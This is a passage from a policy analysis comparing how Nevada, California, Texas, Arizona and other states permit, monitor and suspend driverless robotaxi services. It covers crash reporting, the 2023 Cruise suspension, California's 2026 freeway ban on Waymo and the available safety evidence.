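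- let staff restore a suspended permit once the DMV has restored its own and the company has shown that it fixed the problem.

Tesla objected to publishing operational design domains because they contain trade secrets. Baker's answer was to publish the outline without the underlying technical details. Nevada could do the same for Aviari, whose approved domain the public can't see.

### Crash data and traffic notices

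California also supervises companies more closely than Nevada does after granting a permit. A company with a deployment permit must give the California DMV its full federal crash reports by the federal deadlines. The department can then demand camera footage and sensor readings from the 30 seconds before a crash. Nevada does not require companies to report crashes to its DMV once a car leaves testing.

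The company also reports every quarter how many miles each car drove itself and each time a car stopped in a traffic lane and needed a person to move it. The department can use the mileage to calculate crash rates.

Since 1 July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have also been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, either by leaving it in the car or by sending it afterwards. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked the driving as dangerous.

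The notice identifies the company responsible but is not a fine. It also creates a record, so the department can see whether a mistake was limited to one car or is recurring across the fleet. The department can also send the company questions about an incident and can suspend its permit if it doesn't answer. In Nevada, by contrast, it is unclear which company an officer should cite.

New rules from the same date require a company to answer emergency services' calls within 30 seconds and, at their request, tell its fleet within two minutes to leave or avoid an area. The NTA's August conditions for Las Vegas require a 24-hour contact but set no such time limits.

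From 2028, local authorities will be able to impose penalties of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). That falls well short of what many cities want. Officials and ride-hailing drivers rallied outside the Commission on 29 October for more local control. Murga (2026) reported in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that San Diego transport officials repeated the demand in November after an incident at a trolley station.

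### The Cruise suspension of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its system misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over with the woman still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries, and the first driver fled.

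A human driver caused the first collision, and even an attentive person might not have avoided the second. The dragging was Cruise's own failure because the system pulled over without detecting that someone was under the car, though pulling over is ordinarily a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition.

Cruise met California DMV officials the next day and showed them video. The department later said that the footage it saw ended with the first stop, that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. It received the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole recording at the meeting. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened and had not described the dragging aloud, but that internet trouble had probably kept officials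 from seeing all of the video clearly.

On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect, though Cruise could still test with supervisors. The department's main grounds were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The second ground allowed the department to act without settling every technical question about the crash.

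The Commission suspended Cruise's passenger permit the same day. Under its rules, a company that loses its DMV permit automatically loses its authority to carry passengers.

Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country, and in November it recalled the software in 950 of them. It paid $112,500 to settle the Commission's case over the information it had withheld. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million, and the company paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report to NHTSA. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had carried another driverless passenger in California.

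The state took the fleet off the road without waiting for a court or a federal recall, but not until 22 days after the crash, largely because officials had relied on a presentation by the company. The rules adopted in 2026 address that weakness by giving the department a right to the crash report, video and sensor data.

#### A narrower order against Waymo

The department used its powers again on 11 November 2026, barring Waymo from California's freeways. Three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said that nobody was hurt at the construction site and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving.

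eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reported that Waymo had already limited freeway driving in May, before its recall over construction zones. The department concluded that the cars were still entering construction zones despite the corrections.

Waymo could continue to sell rides on city streets. After a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the department asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet, and Cruise agreed. The current rules let the department order limits on fleet size, area, road type or hours, or require a company to put supervisors back in its cars. A company can get a hearing within 21 days of asking for one, but the order stays in force in the meantime.

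An immediate order requires an "imminent hazard", which the rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the state waits for an investigation to finish. The department has a strong answer if Waymo argues that incidents without injuries don't meet that test, because a car that drives into a freeway work zone could kill someone, and Waymo's cars had kept doing so after a recall.

#### Could Nevada have done the same?

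Nevada probably could not have suspended Cruise as California did, or at least its legal authority to do so would have been less clear. If Cruise's car had been in regular service in Las Vegas, the company would not have owed the Nevada DMV a crash report, and the department might never have asked for the video of the crash. Nevada punishes false documents filed with the DMV, but a video shown at a meeting may not count as one. Nevada's rules also give the department no express power to suspend a robotaxi company's certificate.

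The NTA's 60-day suspension might have stopped Cruise until the company challenged it, but the statute does not let the NTA act on dangers that come from the driving technology. That limit would also make it hard for the NTA to bar Waymo from freeways because of how its cars drive.

Nevada could still have benefited from California's action. Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere, and Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused freeway driving in all its markets. Both companies chose to go further than California's orders required, so other states can't count on companies doing this.

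### The same service in Los Angeles

Suppose Motional and Uber wanted to run the December service in Los Angeles, with about two dozen Ioniq 5s operating without supervisors, only on city streets, from noon to 10 p.m.

Motional would have to start with supervised testing, unless it still holds a valid permit from its earlier testing in California. Its million miles in Las Vegas wouldn't count towards either 50,000-mile requirement, because the miles must be driven under California permits on roads in the intended area. The rules let makers of heavy trucks, but not cars, count some testing done in other states.

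Twenty cars averaging 15 miles an hour for ten hours a day would cover 3,000 miles daily and could finish each 50,000-mile stage in 17 days. Preparing the safety case, answering the department's questions and waiting for its decisions would take much longer than the driving.

The states also differ in who needs the passenger permit. In Nevada, Uber's subsidiary Aviari holds it and Motional apparently has none. In California, a company that sells driverless rides must itself hold a DMV deployment permit, which the DMV issues to the manufacturer of the automated driving system. Motional would therefore most likely need the Commission's passenger permit in its own name. Uber's ride-hailing permit wouldn't cover the service, because the Commission treats robotaxis as a separate category.

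Passengers could presumably still book rides through Uber's app. The CPUC (2025) announced that its current review includes partnerships between self-driving companies and other passenger carriers, so the rules on these partnerships may change.

| | Los Angeles | Las Vegas |
|---|---|---|
| Required test miles | 50,000 with supervisors and 50,000 without | None |
| Safety case | The California DMV reviews a description of it | Not required |
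| Decision that the cars may drive empty | The California DMV | Motional's own certification, filed with the Nevada DMV |
| Holder of the permit to sell rides | Motional, most likely | Aviari |
| Plan for passenger safety | The Commission reviews it | Not required |
| Time to decide on the right to charge | 209 and 241 days for the first two companies | 41 days for Aviari |
| Notice to the city | A list of roads, dates and hours | None under the DMV's rules |

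The Los Angeles service seems unlikely to open in under a year. The Commission alone spent about seven months on Cruise's first application and eight on Waymo's, and Motional would need the DMV's deployment permit before the Commission could approve the service. In Las Vegas, 145 days passed between Aviari's application and the first driverless ride.

Expansion would also be slower. If Motional's California permit listed noon to 10 p.m., running until midnight would require an amended permit, an updated safety case and 25,000 more test miles. A company can avoid this by applying for all hours at the start, but then it must show its cars are safe at all hours.

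### Is the review worth the wait?

The best argument for California's system is that regulators review a company's evidence and can reject a weak safety case before any passenger gets in. They can also limit a new company to a few cars on slow streets at first, as they did with Cruise. Cities learn which roads the cars will use, and the department knows enough about the company's system to ask useful questions when something goes wrong.

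California's system has a less impressive record at preventing trouble. On 10 August 2023 the Commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, and the crash came 53 days later. Waymo passed the state's reviews several times, and its cars still drove into freeway construction zones. The reviews may have prevented other failures, but nobody can count those. In both cases the state protected the public mainly through its power to act afterwards. Nevada could adopt that power without copying the long application process.

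Critics of the process can point to the wait for Waymo's latest expansion. The California DMV approved the larger area on 21 November 2025, and the Commission approved paid rides there 266 days later. Waymo took 68 of those days to apply. The R Street Institute, which favours limited regulation, noted that Waymo had been testing in Sacramento with human drivers because the rules required them.

Delaying driverless cars leads to more deaths if they are safer than the drivers they replace. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that in 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same cities. Waymo ran the study itself, but the study covers far more driving than any state requires before issuing a permit. Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the National Federation of the Blind of California supported Waymo's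 2026 application, for reasons that included fewer impaired drivers and more independence for people who can't drive.

This argument is much stronger for Waymo than for Motional, which began driverless service in December 2026 and has no comparable public record. A nine-month review may do more harm than good if it delays a proven system, but it could prevent a disaster if the system is new. California partly accounts for this: when a company expands, it asks for fewer test miles and lets staff approve the change. But Waymo's 2026 application still took nearly as long as Cruise's first one, and most of that time went to a passenger safety plan for cars the DMV had already cleared to drive.

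## How do Arizona, Texas and other states allow driverless rides?

Most states with driverless ride-hailing, including Nevada, rely largely on the company's own statements when allowing the cars on the road. Arizona requires a written statement and a plan for the police. Texas has required a state authorization since May 2026, but the state must grant it if the application is complete. Georgia, Florida, Tennessee and Colorado set conditions for the car in law and generally don't require a company to apply before driving. Of the eight states with such services, only California evaluates evidence about how the cars drive before allowing them on the road.

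### Where the public can ride

Waymo operates in most of the places with driverless rides. It offered public driverless rides in 14 cities on 1 September 2026, according to its *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). In July, Quartz (2026) had listed the 11 cities other than those three. Las Vegas became the fifteenth in mid-September.

The table covers services that carry the public with no human supervisor aboard.

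| State | Where | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Phoenix | Waymo |
| California | Los Angeles, San Diego, San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo |
| Colorado | Denver | Waymo |
| Florida | Miami, Orlando, Tampa | Waymo; Tesla in Miami |
| Georgia | Atlanta | Waymo |
| Nevada | Las Vegas | Motional, Waymo, Zoox |
| Tennessee | Nashville | Waymo |
| Texas | Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio | Waymo; Tesla in Austin, Dallas and Houston |

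A service that is "open to the public" may still admit riders gradually. In Denver, Waymo began with selected people who had downloaded its app and added others on a rolling basis (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*). It opened to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*).

Tesla is harder to classify because it has removed its human supervisors gradually. It started in Austin in June 2025 with a monitor in each car and began offering some rides without one in January 2026. By August the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists unsupervised launches in Dallas and Houston in April.

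Tesla (2026) told investors that it had launched its Robotaxi service in three Florida cities in July. The Next Web's *Tesla brings its Robotaxi to Miami, and drops the safety monitor* reports that the Miami service had no monitor from its first day, but that doesn't show whether the other two also started without one.

Tesla's position in Las Vegas is also unclear. It has the NTA's approval, and Modern Robotics & A.I. described it in December as sharing the Strip with Motional, but Focal News named only Waymo and Zoox as Motional's rivals there.

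Some well-known services don't belong on the list because their cars still had a person at the wheel. Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area had a safety driver in July, according to Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Tracker* (2026), a page run by a seller of Tesla accessories. Waymo was testing in Detroit with a specialist at the wheel in April and had set no date for public rides, according to Axios' *Waymo speeds across America, including in Detroit* (2026).

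### Arizona: a statement and a plan for the police

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, allowed driverless cars by executive order before the legislature passed a law on them. Executive Order 2015-09, which he signed in August 2015, directed state agencies to support the testing and operation of self-driving cars and provided for pilot programs at universities. Executive Order 2018-04, of 1 March 2018, required a company to send the Arizona Department of Transportation a written statement before running a car with nobody inside.

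Seventeen days later, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. A human supervisor was in the driver's seat, so the new rule for empty cars didn't apply. Uber stopped its tests at once. Arizona had few formal rules to slow it down, and on 26 March, eight days after the crash, Ducey announced that the state was suspending Uber's tests.

Waymo opened its driverless service around Phoenix to the public in October 2020, when the executive order was still its main legal basis. House Bill 2813 wrote the system into state law in 2021. That gave companies more security, because a later governor could have withdrawn the order.

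Under the 2021 act, the company's statement has to acknowledge that:

- the car complies with federal safety standards and carries the federal label, unless it has a federal exemption;
- the car can reach a minimal risk condition if its automated driving system fails;
- the car can obey Arizona's traffic laws, and the company may receive the ticket if it doesn't;
- the car meets the state's title, registration and insurance requirements.

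Nearly all of this is also in Nevada's certificate. The main addition is the line about tickets, which settles a question that Nevada's law leaves open. As in Nevada, the company doesn't have to submit test results or a safety case with the statement, and no official rides in the car before it goes into service.

The company must also submit a law enforcement interaction plan. It covers how police and firefighters can reach someone at the company, tell whether the automated driving system is on, and move or tow the car safely. Nevada's nearest equivalent is the 24-hour contact that the NTA required in August 2026. If a stalled Ioniq 5 blocks a fire engine, firefighters can call that contact, but they might not need to if they had read a plan.

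#### The ride-hailing permit

To sell rides, a company needs a transportation network company permit, the same kind Uber holds for its human drivers. The Arizona Department of Transportation also issues this permit, so one agency receives both filings.

Waymo obtained its permit in January 2018, more than two years before its cars carried the general public without supervisors. Tesla followed a similar order. In 2025 it approached the department about operating around Phoenix both with and without drivers, completed the step for testing with safety drivers in September, and received its ride-hailing permit in November. Basenor's tracker still listed Phoenix as "preparations underway" in July 2026.

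Both companies had permission to charge for rides in Arizona before their cars, or their managers, were ready to do without a supervisor, so neither was waiting for the state to finish a long review.

### Texas: from no permit to a permit

The Texas Legislature authorized driverless cars in 2017 and gave state agencies almost no role in overseeing them. *S.B. No. 2807*, the 2025 act that replaced those rules, shows the old wording it struck out. Under that wording, a car could drive with or without a human aboard if it could obey traffic law, had a recording device, complied with federal law, and had ordinary registration and insurance. The owner counted as the operator for traffic tickets. Companies did not have to apply to the state or notify it before deploying their cars.

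The 2017 law also barred state agencies and cities from imposing their own regulations. This fit the way Texas marketed itself to companies. In a welcome packet, TxDOT, the state transport department, offers them a "business-friendly economic engine" and an "understandable regulatory framework".

#### Why the state changed its mind

The changes in Senate Bill 2807 suggest what legislators thought Texas law lacked, though the bill doesn't state its reasons. It removed the words that kept state agencies from regulating driverless cars but left the ban on city regulation in place. It also made companies identify themselves and their cars, gave firefighters and police a plan to work from, and created a way to stop an unsafe operator. Texas had none of these measures when Cruise's cars blocked streets in Austin in 2023, and the city could do little except collect complaints.

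The timing also fits, since Waymo had begun carrying Uber customers in Austin in March 2025 and Tesla was about to start. The Senate gave the bill final approval on 30 May, by 30 votes to 1, and Tesla launched 23 days later. The bill took effect on 1 September because the House had passed it by 96 votes to 42, four short of the two-thirds needed for it to take effect immediately.

The permit wasn't compulsory yet, because state agencies first had to write rules and the act then gave companies 90 more days. The last of the rules took effect on 27 February 2026. Since 28 May 2026, a company has needed an authorization to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) in *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Operating without one is a misdemeanor, and each day counts as a separate offence.

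#### What a company declares

The applicant gives its contact details, describes its vehicles and acknowledges in writing that each one:

- can obey Texas traffic law;
- has a recording device;
- has an automated driving system that complies with federal law;
- can reach a minimal risk condition if that system fails;
- has a Texas title and registration;
- has the insurance the law requires.

The company must also certify that it has given the Texas Department of Public Safety a plan for emergency crews, much like Arizona's. Under the act, TxDMV "shall approve" an application that meets these requirements. There is no fee and no expiry date. The company has 30 days to report any material change to what it declared.

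Texas now requires a permit, but the process is mostly self-certification. TxDMV can reject an incomplete application, but it cannot reject a complete one over doubts about how well the car drives.

Texas relies heavily on a company's own description of its vehicles, because state officials have no test to check it. The state's definition of an automated motor vehicle covers only Level 4 and 5 cars. In its filing, Tesla declared its Texas robotaxis to be Level 4 after earlier classing its vehicles as Level 2, according to The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026). Both classifications could be accurate, since a robotaxi may run different software from a customer's car and operate within tighter limits.

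#### Who is on the register

Texas publishes information about driverless vehicle companies that Nevada keeps confidential. Anyone can look up whether a company has an authorization, and the state's register provided the first official count of Tesla's robotaxis in Texas, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). In late May 2026, the register listed 577 vehicles for Waymo, 317 for Avride, 47 for Nuro, 42 for Tesla and 35 for Zoox (Quartz, 2026).

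Those figures don't show how many cars are in service. Avride had more than seven times as many cars on the register as Tesla, but a registered car may be in testing, carrying passengers with a supervisor or sitting in a depot. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists emergency plans from 16 companies, several of which make self-driving trucks, but having a plan on file isn't an authorization. Motional isn't among the 16.

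#### When the state can stop a company

TxDMV can act over a car's driving only if the car is "not in safe operational condition" and endangers the public. Under the act, a car endangers the public only if its operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to, so repeatedly blocking a bus lane wouldn't qualify. In a handout for police officers, TxDMV says serious bodily injury includes a substantial risk of death, permanent disfigurement and the lasting loss of a bodily function.

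Before TxDMV can suspend even a dangerous company, it must send the company a notice with the evidence and give it a reasonable period to correct the fault. If the company certifies that it has done so and explains how, the matter ends. Otherwise TxDMV issues a decision, and the company has ten days to ask for a review, which can take ten more. The suspension takes effect only after that.

Suppose a car drags a pedestrian in Houston, as Cruise's did in San Francisco, and TxDMV gives the company two weeks to correct its software. If the company does nothing, and both it and TxDMV take all the time the rules allow, its cars could lawfully keep driving for 34 days after the notice. California suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash, with immediate effect. In Texas, a company can also ask for a hearing after the final decision, and it automatically gets its authorization back if the state doesn't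 hold one within 60 days of that decision.

TxDMV can suspend an authorization immediately over paperwork, for example when a company fails to update its declaration. It might therefore try to stop a dangerous fleet by requesting updated documents and suspending the authorization if they were late. This would be a poor substitute for an emergency power, and TxDMV would have to lift the suspension as soon as the documents arrived.

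The act is also unclear about how many vehicles a suspension would cover. It refers to the authorization "for the vehicle", although a company gets one authorization for all its vehicles. On a narrow reading, TxDMV could stop only the car that crashed, which would make little sense when hundreds of others run the same software. TxDMV describes the power as suspending "the authorization", which suggests that it reads the act more broadly.

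Still, a Texas agency can suspend a robotaxi company if its cars drive dangerously, while neither of Nevada's agencies clearly has that power.

TxDMV opened its public complaint process as enforcement began, TxDMV (2026) announced on 2 June.

#### How would Motional and Uber fit?

If Motional and Uber took their Las Vegas service to Houston, Motional would probably need the TxDMV authorization, since it operates the cars. Uber already has the other permission, a ride-hailing permit from the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. Under the 2025 act, a company with that permit may use driverless cars that it owns or that someone else operates "under a contract with the company", so Uber wouldn't need a subsidiary like Aviari.

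That clause also avoids the doubt in Las Vegas about whether Aviari's permit protects cars that Motional operates. A Houston police officer would also know where to send a ticket, because the act names the authorization holder.

Companies that take their own bookings need the ride-hailing permit too. Tesla got one in 2025, shortly before the requirement took effect, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Secures Texas Rideshare Permit for Robotaxi Operation*. The act exempts driverless cars from the rule that ride-hailing cars must have four doors, which helps Tesla's two-door Cybercab.

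### Georgia, Florida, Tennessee and Colorado

Georgia's 2017 Senate Bill 219 lets a fully autonomous vehicle drive with nobody aboard if it can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition, and if its maker has certified that it meets federal standards. The vehicle must also be registered and insured, and the act ties the insurance to the coverage required of limousines. The company doesn't need a state official's approval first. Waymo started in Atlanta in 2025 through Uber's app. The two companies divide the work the same way as in Motional's Las Vegas service, but Georgia had no special network permit for either to obtain.

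Under Florida's House Bill 311, of 2019, a fully autonomous vehicle doesn't need a licensed human operator, but it must be able to reach a minimal risk condition and comply with federal law. The act requires at least $1 million of liability coverage for "on-demand autonomous vehicle networks", which offer paid rides, but doesn't make them apply for a permit like Nevada's. Local governments can't impose special taxes, fees or requirements, though airports and seaports may charge for access.

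Tennessee's Automated Vehicles Act, also from 2017, takes the same approach. The car must be able to obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition, and it must have the federal label, registration and liability insurance. Sending out an empty car that doesn't meet these conditions is a misdemeanor. In 2015, before it had settled when self-driving cars could drive alone, Tennessee stopped its cities from banning them.

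Colorado's Senate Bill 17-213 lets a company use an automated driving system without state approval if the system can comply with every state and federal law that applies to the driving. Otherwise, the company needs approval from the State Patrol and the state's transport department. Nevada's DMV can similarly exempt a car from a traffic law. Local governments in Colorado can't regulate automated driving separately from human driving.

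### The eight states compared

The table gives the rules for Arizona, Georgia, Florida, Tennessee and Colorado as the states first passed them, and lawmakers may have amended the details since. "Ordinary" means that driverless cars follow the same rule as other cars or ride-hailing companies.

| State | Before an empty car drives | Passenger permit | Fleet limit | Insurance | Crash reports to the state | Power to suspend | Local powers |
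|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Company certifies to the DMV | Special permit from the NTA | Yes | $1.5 million during a ride | Test crashes; two summary reports from ride companies | NTA, except over driving technology | Very few, apart from airports |
| California | DMV reviews evidence | Special permit from the Commission | Case by case | $5 million for testing | Full federal reports, plus data on request | DMV, at once in an emergency | Penalties for blocking emergency crews from 2028 |
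| Texas | Company declares; TxDMV must approve if complete | Ordinary | None | $1 million during a ride | Ordinary | TxDMV, after time to correct | No special rules |
| Arizona | Company files a statement and police plan | Ordinary | None | Ordinary | Ordinary | State suspended Uber's tests in 2018 | Very few, apart from airports |
| Georgia | No application | Ordinary | None | Tied to limousine cover | Ordinary | No special procedure | State ride-hailing law prevails |
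| Florida | No application | None like Nevada's | None | $1 million during a ride | Ordinary | No special procedure | No special rules, apart from ports' fees |
| Tennessee | No application | Ordinary | None | Set by the 2017 act | Ordinary | No special procedure | No bans |
| Colorado | No application if the car can obey all the laws | Ordinary | None | Ordinary | Ordinary | No special procedure | No special rules |

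"Ordinary" in the sixth column means that the state relies on the police report and on what NHTSA collects. Federal crash reporting applies in every row, so serious robotaxi crashes are still reported in these states.

### What is unusual about Nevada?

Like Nevada, Texas and Arizona regulate the driverless vehicle separately from the ride service. A company there needs one filing for the vehicle and a permit to charge fares. In both states, that permit is the one every ride-hailing company needs, while Nevada created a separate permit for driverless cars, with its own application, fees, public notice and vote by commissioners.

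Of the states on the list, only California requires as much procedure as Nevada before a robotaxi business can charge for rides. That makes Nevada's process look closer to California's than it is, because Nevada's requirements for the driving itself are about as demanding as Arizona's.

#### Does any other state cap the fleet?

The NTA's approvals limit each company's fleet for its first 12 months. None of the other seven states seems to have a standing equivalent.

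The Texas act doesn't limit the number of cars, and an authorization holder can add cars to its list or remove them. California comes closest to Nevada's cap, because its DMV can order a company to run fewer cars and the state's first permit for paid driverless rides, issued to Cruise, allowed only 30. But California bases its limits on a particular company's evidence or conduct. The federal cap of 2,500 exempted vehicles is more like Nevada's because it is fixed in advance, though it applies only to unconventional designs such as Zoox's.

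Nevada's cap on fleet size is distinctive, but it is much less clear that it restrains any company. Nevada approved the 5,000 cars Tesla requested, about 119 times as many as Tesla had on the Texas register after nearly a year of service there. Waymo requested and received approval for 1,000 cars in Clark County alone, and it had 577 in all of Texas.

A ceiling could still be useful if the NTA required companies that reached it to show how their first thousand cars had performed, but Chapter 706B contains no such test. For now, the limit mainly gives the county a maximum number of robotaxis to expect. The Texas register is more useful for this purpose because it counts actual cars.

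#### One company, four launches

Waymo provided a rough test of how much these procedures delay a service. On 8 July 2026 it announced that it would soon remove the specialists from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, and carry only employees at first. Only two of the four cities are in states that require a company to get a special permit before charging for rides.

Public rides began in San Diego, Tampa and Denver on 1 September and in Las Vegas on 14 September. California had approved paid rides in San Diego on 14 August (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*). Nevada gave its approval six days later.

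The permits may still have slowed Waymo down. It had applied in California in January, possibly starting early to be ready on time, and Tampa and Denver might have opened sooner if Waymo hadn't been preparing four cities together. But the episode suggests that a permit requirement doesn't necessarily keep a capable company out for years. Waymo could plan around the permits because it already had a tested system, lawyers who knew the process and other cities to earn money in. The same delay would affect Motional much more, because it has a couple of dozen cars and this is its first driverless service.

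### Are the stricter states safer?

Nobody seems to have shown whether they are. The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, which published an analysis in September 2026 of more than 270 million driverless miles through the end of June. It reported 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places, and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes overall. That is 841 fewer injury-causing crashes, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,026.

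Waymo did the analysis itself and chose the human benchmark, but the gap is so large that a modest error in the benchmark wouldn't erase it. The analysis is good evidence about Waymo's cars, but it is nearly useless as evidence about regulation, and would be even if an outsider had done it.

The analysis covers Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, so it combines California's reviewed permits with the much lighter rules of Arizona, Georgia and Texas. Splitting the total by state wouldn't help much in judging the rules, because a difference in crash rates could easily come from Phoenix's wide, straight roads or San Francisco's hills, fog and crowds. The sample doesn't include Las Vegas.

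A lightly regulated state can also look safe partly because a stricter state regulates the same company. Waymo uses the same driving technology across its cities, so any improvements it made to satisfy California officials presumably also benefit passengers in Phoenix. When California barred Waymo from freeways in November, the company stopped using them in all its markets.

#### Comparing companies instead

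Companies are hard to compare because too much differs between them at once. Federal reports recorded 17 incidents involving Tesla's robotaxis in Austin from July 2025 to April 2026, according to the news site Parameter. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reports Tesla's claim of one million unsupervised miles, but the two figures together do not give a reliable crash rate.

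The incident count and the million miles can't be combined into a reliable incident rate. Tesla had a monitor in every Austin car until January 2026, so many of the incidents probably happened on supervised miles, which the million-mile figure excludes. That figure also includes miles driven outside Austin and outside the ten months in which the incidents were counted. An "incident" can be anything from a serious crash to another car rolling into a stationary robotaxi, and it is hard to tell which occurred when companies can ask NHTSA to withhold their description of what happened.

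A million miles is also very few for measuring how often serious injuries happen. Waymo's 270 million miles are enough to estimate the rate of rare crashes. Motional's record in Las Vegas can't yet show whether its cars are more or less safe than Waymo's, let alone whether Nevada's rules affected their safety.

A useful comparison would track the same software on similar roads under different state rules, with miles and crashes counted the same way everywhere. California now collects both, but Nevada doesn't collect mileage.

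California's stricter rules have slowed Tesla's move to driverless service there. Tesla has run cars without monitors in Texas and Florida, where it could start on its own declaration or with no application, but its Bay Area service still had a person in the driver's seat in July. Whether this makes Californians safer depends on how Tesla's system drives when nobody is there to correct it. California would want evidence from 50,000 miles of supervised driving before letting the cars run that way.
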